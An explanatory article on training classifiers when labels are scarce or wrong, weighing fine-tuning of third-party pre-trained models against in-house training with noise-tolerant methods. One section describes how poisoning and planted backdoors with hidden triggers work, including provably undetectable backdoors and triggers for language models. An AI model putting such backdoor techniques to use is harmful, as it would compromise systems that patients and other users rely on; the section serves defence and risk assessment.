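# Training AI models with poor labels and without untrusted pre-trained models

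## Why poor labels lead developers to other people's models

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might sort chest scans into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", or messages into "spam" and "not spam". Most classifiers for images and text are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by running the network on examples, comparing each output with the right answer, called a label, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, over many passes through the examples. Good labels are expensive, and a developer who lacks them usually starts from a model that another company, university or individual has already trained. The developer then needs fewer labels, but depends on weights that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code.

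### How labels fail

Sometimes developers have too few expert labels. Labeling scans takes radiologists away from treating patients, so a hospital may own tens of thousands of images and have expert labels for only a few hundred. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) describes the same situation in fraud detection and content moderation, where software or crowd workers label a very large set cheaply and experts check a small part of it.

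Labels can also be wrong, and the noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong. Some errors, such as misclicks, are random and equally likely on every example. Others follow a pattern. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, annotators may mistake wolves for huskies at the same rate regardless of the photograph. Annotators also mislabel blurry X-rays more often than sharp ones.

Random errors largely cancel out in a big collection, and patterned ones do not. Take a scan x, and write η(x) for the probability that a patient with such a scan has the disease. Let ρ₊ be the share of diseased scans that carry the label "healthy", and ρ₋ the share of healthy scans that carry the label "diseased". The probability that x carries the label "diseased" is then

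(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · η(x) + ρ₋.

If 20% of healthy scans and 20% of diseased scans are mislabeled, a scan that is equally likely to be either (η = 0.5) still has a 50% chance of being labeled "diseased", so a classifier that learns the labels faithfully keeps the correct decision threshold. But if 30% of healthy scans and 10% of diseased scans are mislabeled, the chance of a "diseased" label reaches 50% at η = 1/3. The classifier will then call some patients ill who are up to twice as likely to be healthy, and training on more scans with the same error rates won't fix this.

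Suppose a hospital has 50,000 chest scans and wants to train a classifier for pneumonia. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and about 20% of the labels are wrong. Doctors have checked the labels of 200 scans, which are too few to train a large network from scratch. Even as a test set, they give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a classifier gets 85% of them right, its true accuracy may be anywhere from about 80% to 90%. Any checked scan used for training can't also be used for testing.

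Real collections look a lot like this. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, studied public sets that include MIMIC-CXR (377,110 images) and CheXpert (224,316). A program labeled both sets by parsing radiologists' reports. It recorded pneumonia for one report that said "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from either set and agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. This figure doesn't measure the noise rate of the whole collection, because the sample had 20 images for each of six labels, which gave rare, difficult findings as much weight as common ones. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images.

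Doctors' labels are also imperfect. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites day-to-day error rates of 3–5% for radiologists and disagreement near 25% on some tasks. Using a language model to label their reports doesn't solve the problem, particularly when the disease is rare. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) gives the example of a disease with 10% prevalence and a language model that correctly labels 95% of the disease-free reports as negative. Of 1,000 reports, 900 come from patients without the disease, and 45 of those get a false positive label. Even if the model catches all 100 real cases, almost a third of its positive labels are wrong.

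### Why networks memorise wrong labels

A large network that trains for long enough on wrong labels usually ends up reproducing them. In the classic demonstration, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, but the networks still fitted them perfectly. They did the same when only some of the labels were random, whatever the proportion. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, a network trained on purely random labels can do no better than guessing on new images, which means 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

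Such networks can fit wrong labels because they have far more adjustable weights than there are training examples, which leaves room for an exception for every odd label. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats this surplus of weights as central to the puzzle. Training measures only agreement with the recorded label, right or wrong. Once the network fits the correctly labelled majority, most of the remaining error comes from the wrong labels, and the only way to reduce it further is to fit those labels too. The network then also gives wrong answers for new inputs that resemble the mislabelled examples.

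Networks usually learn simple patterns from correct labels first and fit the labels that contradict those patterns later, a finding that *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces to Arpit and colleagues. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) followed this process in a small network of 669,706 weights trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They changed a fixed share of the labels to random wrong digits and trained the network for 200 passes over the data.

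| Noise rate | Best accuracy on new images | Accuracy after 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% |

At the hospital's rate of 20%, the network still gave the true digit for 96.3% of the mislabelled training images after five passes, and its accuracy on new images peaked at about the sixth pass. By the end of training, it gave the false label for 97.9% of the mislabelled images.

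Networks learn patterned errors much sooner than random ones. When Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of the labels to the next digit up, the network gave the false label for 21% of the mislabelled images after one pass through the training data, compared with less than 1% for random errors at the same rate. The network had learned the error as a rule and applied it about as often to correctly labelled images. This is a problem for hospitals whose software repeatedly misreads the same phrases.

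There are exceptions. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks fitted wrong labels before correct ones when each weight update used the whole training set. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), five architectures memorised all the random labels in some runs on pictures of cats and dogs, but their test error stayed close to the lowest it had reached. So memorisation does not always do damage, but a developer with 200 trustworthy labels has little way of knowing beforehand whether it will.

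### What a pre-trained model supplies

Developers can partly overcome poor labels by starting from a pre-trained network. Pre-training means first training a network on a large, general collection of data, often by self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels. The program hides a patch of an image or a word of a sentence, and the network has to fill it in. The pre-trained network is called a base model, or a foundation model if it is large and general.

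For classification, the useful part of a pre-trained model is the encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features. Two scans of the same healthy chest differ in nearly every pixel if one is shifted by a centimetre, but a good encoder gives them almost the same features, and gives a chest with pneumonia different ones. A classifier then only has to find a boundary between groups that are already separate, and a couple of hundred labels may be enough for that. Without the encoder, the model would have to learn to recognise edges, ribs and lungs, as well as the disease, from those same labels. The encoder reduces the number of labels needed only if its features separate what the developer cares about, and an encoder trained on nothing but holiday photographs may miss a faint shadow on a lung.

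Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on the developer's own task. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Methods that need less computation train a small add-on called an adapter, or leave the encoder unchanged and train a simple classifier on its features, called a linear probe. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that such methods let even individual developers adapt a foundation model at fairly low cost. Fine-tuning doesn't correct wrong labels, and a large network under full fine-tuning can still memorise the hospital's 10,000 errors. It does give the hospital the option of relying on its 200 good labels, but the encoder then consists of third-party weights, the learned numbers of a model that someone else trained.

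### What a developer trusts in a download

Developers who use someone else's model must first trust the file and the code that loads it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists what comes with a model from a public hub: loading scripts, adapters, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes. A repository can contain code that runs when the model loads. An adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights. The weights are large and opaque, so inspecting the file does little to show whether it can be trusted.

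The maker of a pre-trained model could have trained it to misbehave or edited its weights before release. Even an honest maker may have used bad data. Foundation models learn from collections too big for anyone to read through, and an outsider who slips material into such a collection may influence the model. In a presentation on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev says an attacker needs to alter only about 0.001% of the data to induce failures.

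The maker may also have started from somebody else's model, which may itself have been built on an earlier one. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) covers 109,211 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Of the base models among them, 42.8% were themselves fine-tuned from earlier models, and one model's chain of dependency had a depth of 40. Because 161 base models accounted for 90.1% of all the models in the study, a fault in one popular base model could reach many models built on it. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) concludes from earlier security research that risks can spread through this kind of reuse.

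A developer needs to know the model's provenance to check any of this. Provenance is the record of who made the model, what data and earlier models they used, and what anyone has changed since. Often no full record exists. According to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), people who publish or reuse models rarely trace a model's ancestry. Both groups want to, but makers don't document base models, and the records are scattered across several sites.

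### Backdoors, and why good test scores cannot rule them out

Poisoning means altering training data or labels so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a signal chosen by the attacker. The trigger might be a small grey square in one corner of a scan. For language models, Li and colleagues list triggers that include single words, long templates, topics and cues that work across languages. An attacker can plant a backdoor through poisoning, sometimes by altering only the labels, or by editing the model's weights directly if they have access to them.

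A backdoored model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. A competent attacker keeps both high. Suppose the hospital downloads a classifier with a clean accuracy of 90% that returns "no pneumonia" for 99% of the scans with the grey square. The hospital can get a fair estimate of the clean accuracy from its 200 checked scans, but it can't estimate the attack success rate, because nobody there knows about the square. Even if one ordinary scan in 10,000 had such a mark by chance, the probability of finding one among the 200 would be about 2%, and a single odd mistake would not stand out among the twenty or so expected ones.

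Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) formalized this problem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on applications the firm has never seen, and the accuracy is fine. Meanwhile, the firm sells customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval.

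One of their constructions can add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Even a tester who can run both the original and the altered classifier has no feasible way to find an input on which they differ without the key, so a good test score is no evidence that a backdoor is absent. A second construction stays hidden even from someone with all the weights and training data. The proofs assume, as most of cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time. The second also covers only particular training methods for fairly simple models, so it doesn't show that every backdoor in a modern network is undetectable.

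### Five answers

A developer in the hospital's position can choose among five courses, or combine them.

- Fine-tune a third-party model, and accept the dependence for the sake of the labels it saves.
- Train everything in-house, with methods that tolerate wrong or scarce labels.
- Accept only weights of proven origin, with a record that others can verify.
- Test third-party weights for planted behaviour, and clean them before use.
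- Use the third-party model only to label data, and train a separate model on those labels so that no outside weights end up in the finished system.

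## The case for fine-tuning a third-party model

Developers with few or unreliable labels have good reason to fine-tune a third-party model, because a pre-trained model has much less left to learn from their labels. How much less depends on the fine-tuning method.

### Linear probes, full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

A linear probe leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. The developer runs every training image through the encoder once and stores the features, say 768 numbers per image. For each class, the probe multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds an offset. It then predicts the class with the highest total. Training adjusts only these weights and offsets. With ten classes, there are 10 × 768 weights and 10 offsets, or 7,690 trainable numbers, compared with about 87 million in the encoder.

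The hospital only has to tell pneumonia from no pneumonia, so its probe needs a single total and has 769 numbers to learn. That's still more than the hospital's 200 checked labels, so an unrestrained probe could fit all 200 even if they were random. The method still works if the encoder already separates scans of sick and healthy lungs. Developers also add a penalty on large weights, which makes the probe less likely to rely on quirks of one or two scans.

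Alternatively, the hospital could train the probe on all 50,000 scans with their software labels and keep the 200 checked scans for testing. A linear classifier with 769 adjustable numbers can match arbitrary labels on only about 1,500 scans, so it cannot memorise 10,000 random errors. It can still learn errors that follow a pattern.

Full fine-tuning starts in the same way, with a new classifier on top of the encoder. For each batch of images, the training program works backwards from the output to calculate how a slight change in each of the 87 million weights would affect the error, then adjusts them all to reduce it. The adjustments are small so that training doesn't wipe out what the encoder already does well. Updating every weight lets the encoder pick up details that its original training ignored, such as a faint shadow on a lung, but it also brings back the capacity to memorise wrong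 labels.

Full fine-tuning often adds little over a linear probe. Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024), in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, cite several studies in which the gains were marginal. Full fine-tuning can also make a model less robust. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) tested a pre-trained model on images with added noise, blur, fog and similar defects, where its average accuracy was 56.0%. When the whole model was then fine-tuned on each of seven other image collections, the average fell in five cases, to 51.3% in the worst. Linear probes on four of the same collections kept it between 54.5% and 56.2%.

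Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a compromise between the two. Most of an encoder's weights sit in large tables called matrices. LoRA keeps each original matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small. With d = k = 768 and r = 8, A reduces 768 numbers to 8, and B expands them back to 768. Training adjusts the 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 numbers in A and B and leaves the 589,824 numbers in W₀ unchanged. If the developer adapts two such matrices in each of an encoder's twelve layers, the total is about 295,000 trainable numbers, or 0.3% of the encoder.

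### Fine-tuning on wrong labels

A low-rank correction also makes wrong labels harder to memorise. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, proves that a rank-r correction to one matrix can't fit every possible set of labels once there are more than r(d + k − r) examples, which comes to 12,224 for the matrix above. The guarantee is weak, because it shows only that some sets of labels can't be fitted, and a real model has many adapted matrices. But in Steele's experiments on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, adapters of rank 2 and 4 couldn't fit all the labels when many were wrong, while adapters of rank 32 and 64 came close even when 40% were wrong.

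Steele didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Kim and colleagues did in 2024, at noise rates of 20–60%, and found that LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust to the noise. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) found a related effect: language models memorised less of their training text under LoRA than under full fine-tuning and still did their tasks well.

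Developers can also use adapters to find wrong labels. Steele trained a low-rank and a high-rank adapter on the same data and flagged the examples that only the high-rank one fit. With 30% of the AG News labels randomly changed, this caught 91% of the wrong labels, and 91% of the flagged labels were wrong. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the figures were only 60% and 72%. Retraining without the flagged examples didn't raise accuracy on AG News, where ordinary training with LoRA had already reached 91.5%, so the method is more useful for choosing which labels an expert should recheck. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) trains a similar pair of adapters, one to fit the correct labels and the other to fit the wrong ones.

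Another approach requires no training. To classify a new scan, a program looks up the training scans with the most similar features and takes a vote among their labels. Suppose the 15 nearest scans all show healthy lungs and each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The vote is wrong only if eight or more of the labels are wrong, which happens about 0.4% of the time. Bozkurt and Ortega refine this method in *Robust Classification under Noisy Labels* (2025) by estimating how reliable each training label is and weighting its vote accordingly. Their version beat the plain vote on CIFAR-10 and DermaMNIST, a set of skin images. The 0.4% figure assumes independent errors, however. Software that misreads the same phrase every time may mislabel a whole group of similar scans.

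Methods designed for training from scratch don't always work well on a pre-trained model. Researchers have developed special loss functions, the formulas that score a network's errors during training, to compensate for labels that are incomplete, imprecise or wrong. In *Weakly Supervised Classification with Pre-Trained Models*, Li, Wang and Sugiyama (2026) applied existing losses of this kind to a pre-trained vision transformer, a common type of image network. The network overfitted severely, its features lost quality, and its performance got worse. To address this, they put two classifiers on top of the encoder and alternated between selecting reliable labels and efficiently fine-tuning on them. A developer therefore can't assume that combining a large pre-trained model with a noise-tolerant loss will produce a robust system.

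### TURTLE and learning without labels

The strongest evidence for how much a good encoder supplies comes from TURTLE, a method by Gadetsky and colleagues that uses no labels. It takes a set of images, the number of classes and one or more pre-trained encoders, and searches for the division into classes that people would have made. It relies on the observation that in a good encoder's feature space, a straight boundary can usually separate the categories people care about with a wide margin, which is the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples.

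TURTLE starts with a rough guess at a labelling. In each encoder's feature space, it trains a linear classifier to reproduce the guess, and it then adjusts the guess to make the classifiers' job easier. It repeats these steps many times while the encoders stay fixed. If φₖ(x) stands for the features that encoder k gives image x, wₖ for the linear classifier in that space and τ(x) for the current guess at the label, TURTLE looks for the τ that minimises

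Σₖ Σₓ L(wₖφₖ(x), τ(x)) − γ Σₖ H(τ̄ₖ).

L is the usual classification error. Gadetsky and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, reducing L favours labellings with wide margins. The second term prevents the trivial solution of putting every image in one class, which would be the easiest labelling for the classifiers to learn. τ̄ₖ is the share of images in each class according to the part of the guess based on encoder k, and the entropy H is largest when the classes are equally big. The constant γ, usually 10, sets the second term's weight.

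Gadetsky and colleagues compared TURTLE with CLIP on 26 image collections. CLIP is trained on images and their captions, and can classify images from a written description of each class. With CLIP's encoder, TURTLE roughly matched CLIP's average accuracy without seeing any descriptions. With DINOv2 as a second encoder, TURTLE was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the CLIP model with the largest vision transformer tested, and beat it on 15 of the 26 collections. The difference varied widely, with TURTLE 35 points ahead on satellite images and 20 points behind on facial expressions. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, TURTLE reached 72.9%, while linear probes trained on all the labels reached 84.4% with CLIP's features and 86.2% with DINOv2's. With only CLIP's encoder, TURTLE came within three points of a fully supervised probe on five of the 26 collections.

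These figures slightly overstate TURTLE's performance, because it produces unnamed groups and the evaluation used the true labels to find the best match between groups and classes. The hospital could use some of its 200 checked scans to do this matching. A harder problem is that the formula doesn't refer to pneumonia. If the encoder separates men from women, or one scanner from another, more cleanly than sick lungs from healthy ones, TURTLE may well group the scans that way instead. The entropy term also favours groups of equal size, which makes it poorly suited to a rare disease.

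TURTLE may be more useful as a first step. *Unsupervised Transfer Clustering for Mitigating Cold Start in Active Prompt Learning* (2026) uses TURTLE's output as pseudo-labels for active learning. Pseudo-labels are labels that a model assigns and a developer then treats as true, and in active learning a program picks the examples that people should label next. A hospital that can afford another 200 expert labels could get them for a well-spread sample of scans instead of a random one.

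### The security argument for open weights

Supporters of third-party models also make a security argument for those with open weights, which anyone can download. The hospital can run the model on its own computers, so no scan leaves the building. It can feed the model any input, record what every layer computes and keep testing for as long as it likes. The weights also stay the same until someone at the hospital replaces them, so earlier tests still apply.

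A hosted model runs on a company's servers and accepts requests over the internet. The hospital would have to trust the company with its scans and trust that the model hasn't changed since the last test. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, point out that users can't fine-tune or diagnose such a model on their own machines. Supporters of open weights can add that in-house training also requires trust, since it relies on outside software and often outside data.

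This is a good reason not to rent a model, but a weaker reason not to train one from scratch. The hospital can examine all 87 million weights and still not know what they do, and some planted behaviour survives fine-tuning. Open weights do let a developer test and repair a model, but only if the developer has the skill and time.

### Faults that nobody planted

A third-party model can also pass on ordinary mistakes, even without an attacker. Large pre-training datasets contain wrong labels and captions that don't match their images, and a developer who downloads the model usually can't see these errors.

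Chen and colleagues measured the effect by creating such errors deliberately. They pre-trained two kinds of image network on ImageNet with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels randomly changed. They also trained CLIP-style models on up to 27 million images, with the same shares of captions swapped. They then adapted each network to new tasks with linear probes, LoRA or full fine-tuning. The test images were of the same kind as the adaptation images in 14 tasks and of a different kind in others, such as sketches for a classifier adapted on photographs.

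When the test images were of the same kind as the training images, networks pre-trained with 5% or 10% wrong labels often did slightly better than those pre-trained with clean labels, and accuracy fell only at higher noise rates. When the test images were of a different kind, even 5% noise reduced accuracy, and more noise reduced it further. Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap between clean and noisy models more than LoRA did, and LoRA narrowed it more than a linear probe. Full fine-tuning almost closed the gap for the smaller network but left a significant one for the larger.

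The hospital's 200 checked scans come from its own machines and patients, so a test on them could make a slightly faulty encoder look as good as a clean one, or better. The fault would show up later, perhaps when the hospital buys a new scanner or shares the classifier with a clinic with different patients.

To explain the pattern, Chen and colleagues looked at how a network's features vary across a set of images. In networks with noisy pre-training, the variation spread over more independent directions, and the strongest direction accounted for less of it. They think a few extra directions help tell familiar classes apart, but as more are added, most of the new ones only reflect the label errors. The drop in the strongest direction's share coincided with worse results on unfamiliar images at every noise rate.

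Their repair, NMTune, works on the features and leaves the encoder alone. It adds a small network that transforms the features before they reach the classifier, and trains both on the developer's own labels with the loss

L = L_CE + 0.01 · (L_MSE + L_COV + L_SVD).

The first term is the ordinary classification error. L_MSE keeps the new features close to the old ones, L_COV penalizes features that duplicate each other, and L_SVD rewards a stronger leading direction. NMTune needs only the features, so it also works on hosted models that return them.

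Chen and colleagues tried NMTune on models that real developers use. For a model trained on two billion captioned images from the web, it raised average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images from 66.9% with a linear probe to 70.3%. The small network without the three extra terms reached 68.4%, so almost half of the gain came from having more layers. Nobody knows how many labels were wrong in that model's training data, so the improvement doesn't prove that NMTune undid the damage from noise. NMTune also did worse than a plain linear probe when more than about 40% of the developer's own labels were wrong. It improved results on self-supervised language models such as BERT and GPT-2, but the experiments with deliberately added noise covered only pre-training with labels or captions, so they don't show whether noise affects self-supervised encoders in the same way.

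Language models inherit cognitive biases as well as the effects of wrong labels. These biases are systematic errors of judgement like those that psychologists study in people. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured 32 of them and checked which models had similar profiles. The profiles depended more on pre-training than on the instruction data used in fine-tuning.

### When many systems share a base model

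If many developers start from the same base model, their models may make the same mistakes. Suppose two hospitals use classifiers that each miss 10% of pneumonia cases. If the errors are independent, a patient with pneumonia who gets a second opinion from the other hospital's classifier has a 1% chance of being missed twice. If both classifiers fail on the same patients, the chance is 10%, and the second opinion doesn't help. Researchers call this reliance on one model, or a few similar ones, algorithmic monoculture.

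*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that systems built on one base model failed the same people most often when developers used linear probes. So the fine-tuning method that leaves the least room for memorising wrong labels also seems to preserve the most of the base model's errors. But leaving more weights unchanged doesn't reliably lead to more shared failures. In the study's language experiments, a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced about as many shared failures as full fine-tuning.

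*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against about 13% for random guesses. A shared architecture raised the rate by about 8 percentage points, and a shared developer by about 7. In a smaller comparison of 71 models, two Meta models chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong; one appears to be built on a close relative of the other. Training on another model's outputs may have a similar effect. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on the outputs of one teacher shared more weaknesses with each other than the models they started from did.

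But supporters of third-party models can reply that, in the same data, most of the agreement remained when the models had different makers and architectures. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is. Avoiding a popular base model therefore may not avoid its errors. This argument is weaker for hospitals, because large language models learn from much the same web text, while two hospitals that train from scratch on their own scans would share far less data.

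Some researchers doubt that the measurements show a problem. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions are compared. For example, if a question has one tempting wrong answer, two unrelated models may both choose it, and a comparison with random guessing will make them look too alike. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere.

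Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market suggests that such rejection can persist without a single dominant model. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If each had picked its quarter at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the difference is harm.

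Developers who discover a fault in a base model can also switch to another, and may not need new labels to do so. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) tested this on chest X-rays with 18 public models. The researchers ran unlabelled scans through an old and a new encoder, then fitted a linear formula that converts the new features into the old ones so that the existing classifier could use them. One classifier for fluid around the lungs, trained on an encoder called RAD-DINO, had a 0.886 probability of ranking a random scan with the condition above one without it. After the switch to Google's MedGemma, the probability was 0.894. The classifier doesn't change, so any errors it learned from the hospital's labels or the old encoder's features may carry over.

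## Training from scratch when some labels are wrong

The opposite approach is to use no outside weights. The developer starts from random weights, which can't contain anyone else's faults or backdoors, but has to get more out of the available data. For the hospital, that means training on 50,000 scans while limiting the damage from the 10,000 wrong labels. The main methods for this date from 2016 to 2020, and researchers are still refining them.

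### Kinds of label noise

Researchers classify label noise by what the errors depend on. Under uniform, or symmetric, noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and every wrong class is equally likely. With K classes and a noise rate of ε, an image keeps its true label with probability 1 − ε and gets each of the other labels with probability ε/(K − 1). Under class-dependent, or asymmetric, noise, the chances depend on the true class, so trucks may often be mislabeled as cars but rarely as frogs. Under input-dependent noise, the chances also depend on the individual image, so a blurry X-ray may be more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one.

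Most experiments use uniform or class-dependent noise, because researchers can easily produce it by randomly changing labels in a clean collection. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) examined how human errors compare by paying crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, comes in several versions. Individual workers' labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three was wrong 9% of the time. The hardest version uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, which makes 40% of its labels wrong. A companion set, CIFAR-100N, has 100 classes, one worker per image and a noise rate of 40%. Some of these errors are debatable. Several photographs officially labelled "flatfish" show a man holding up the fish, and workers tended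 to choose "man".

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the errors depended only on the true class. They split each class into five groups of images with similar features. If only the class mattered, workers would have mistaken the deer in one group for horses about as often as the deer in another. The groups differed far more than chance could explain (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), so the noise was input-dependent. This is a problem for methods whose guarantees assume that noise depends only on the class.

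### The transition matrix and forward correction

If noise is uniform or class-dependent, a noise transition matrix, T, contains all the error rates. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i is labeled j. For example, if 10% of the hospital's healthy scans are labeled "pneumonia" and 30% of its pneumonia scans are labeled "healthy", the row for healthy scans is (0.9, 0.1) and the row for pneumonia scans is (0.3, 0.7).

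Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, used this matrix to correct the training loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −log f, where f is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. Forward correction first converts the network's prediction of the true class into a prediction of the label. If the network gives a scan an 80% chance of being healthy and a 20% chance of showing pneumonia, the expected label probabilities are

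(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = (0.78, 0.22).

The training program compares these converted probabilities with the recorded label. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses the network's own prediction.

The correction makes the most difference when the network is confidently right about a mislabelled scan. Say it gives a healthy scan a 99% chance of being healthy, but the label is "pneumonia". The ordinary loss is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. With the correction, the expected chance of a "pneumonia" label is 10.6% and the loss is about 2.2, so training pushes the network less strongly to change a correct answer.

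Patrini and colleagues prove that, with the right T, unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising the corrected loss on noisy labels gives the same classifier as minimising the ordinary loss on clean ones. But real training sets are finite, and Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) point out in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* that a network large enough to memorise its training set still reaches the lowest corrected loss by doing so. In the example, a network that memorises the false label gives that label a probability of 70% after conversion, while a network that predicts the right answer gives the false label only 10%. Forward correction therefore reduces the advantage of memorising but doesn't remove it.

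The developer also needs to know T. The hospital could estimate it by comparing the software's labels with the correct labels for its 200 checked scans. If 50 of those scans show pneumonia and the software called 15 of the 50 healthy, the estimated error rate is 30%, but the true rate could be below 20% or above 40%. A task with 100 classes has 9,900 such rates, far too many to estimate from a few hundred checked labels.

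Patrini and colleagues also found a way to estimate T without checked labels. They train an ordinary network on the noisy labels, find the image with the highest predicted probability of class i, and assume that this image really belongs to class i. The network's predicted probabilities for that image become row i of T. For example, if the scan that looks most like pneumonia has a predicted 70% chance of the label "pneumonia" and a 30% chance of "healthy", the method estimates that 30% of pneumonia scans are labelled "healthy". The method requires unmistakable examples of every class and a network that accurately predicts the noisy labels' probabilities. A network that has memorised its labels gives nearly all of them a probability close to 100%, so the estimate shows hardly any noise.

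The estimate can fail badly. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, Patrini and colleagues changed 60% of the labels to a similar class. Forward correction with the true T reached 68.4% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training on clean labels. With an estimated T it reached 15.9%, slightly less than with no correction. At that noise rate most images with a given label belong to another class, so the supposedly unmistakable examples are probably mislabeled.

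When label noise depends on the input, each image needs its own matrix, and one label per image isn't enough to estimate it. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attempt to avoid this problem by estimating a related matrix from a selected subset of examples.

### Losses that limit the influence of wrong labels

Another approach changes the loss and needs no matrix. Cross-entropy grows without limit as f, the probability the network assigns to the given label, approaches zero, so the labels that contradict the network most have the most influence on its weights. Mean absolute error, which for a classifier is proportional to 1 − f, doesn't give those labels extra influence. In theory it tolerates uniform noise as long as the true label remains more common than any single wrong one, but it learns slowly. When Zhang and Sabuncu trained networks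 on the clean labels of CIFAR-100, mean absolute error got no higher than 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes over the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven.

Their generalised cross-entropy loss is a compromise:

L_q = (1 − f^q) / q,

where q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula turns into cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − f. The size of an example's effect on the weights includes the factor f^(q−1). Compare a label with a predicted probability of 1% to one with a predicted probability of 90%. Under cross-entropy, this factor is 90 times as large for the unlikely label. With q = 0.7 it is about four times as large, and under mean absolute error it is the same for both.

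Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated version that ignores any label to which the model assigns a probability below a threshold, such as 50%. Early in training, almost every label may fall below the threshold, so the developer shouldn't use the truncated version from the start.

Generalised cross-entropy requires neither clean labels nor a known noise rate, although a developer with some checked labels can choose q better. Its weakness is that it also reduces the influence of correct labels to which the network assigns low probability. A correct "pneumonia" label on an unusual scan would lose influence, for example, and the network may have the most to learn from such scans.

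### Co-teaching

Co-teaching leaves suspicious examples out of training. Because networks usually fit correct labels first, a high loss early in training suggests a wrong label. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks with the same design and different random starting weights. They repeat three steps for each small batch of images:

1. Each network computes its loss on every image in the batch.
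2. Each network selects the images with the lowest losses.
3. Each network updates its weights using the other network's selection.

The networks swap selections to stop errors from building up. If a network trained on its own selection, training would lower the loss on any mislabeled example it had selected, and the network would keep selecting that example. The other network has different starting weights, so it is less likely to make the same mistake.

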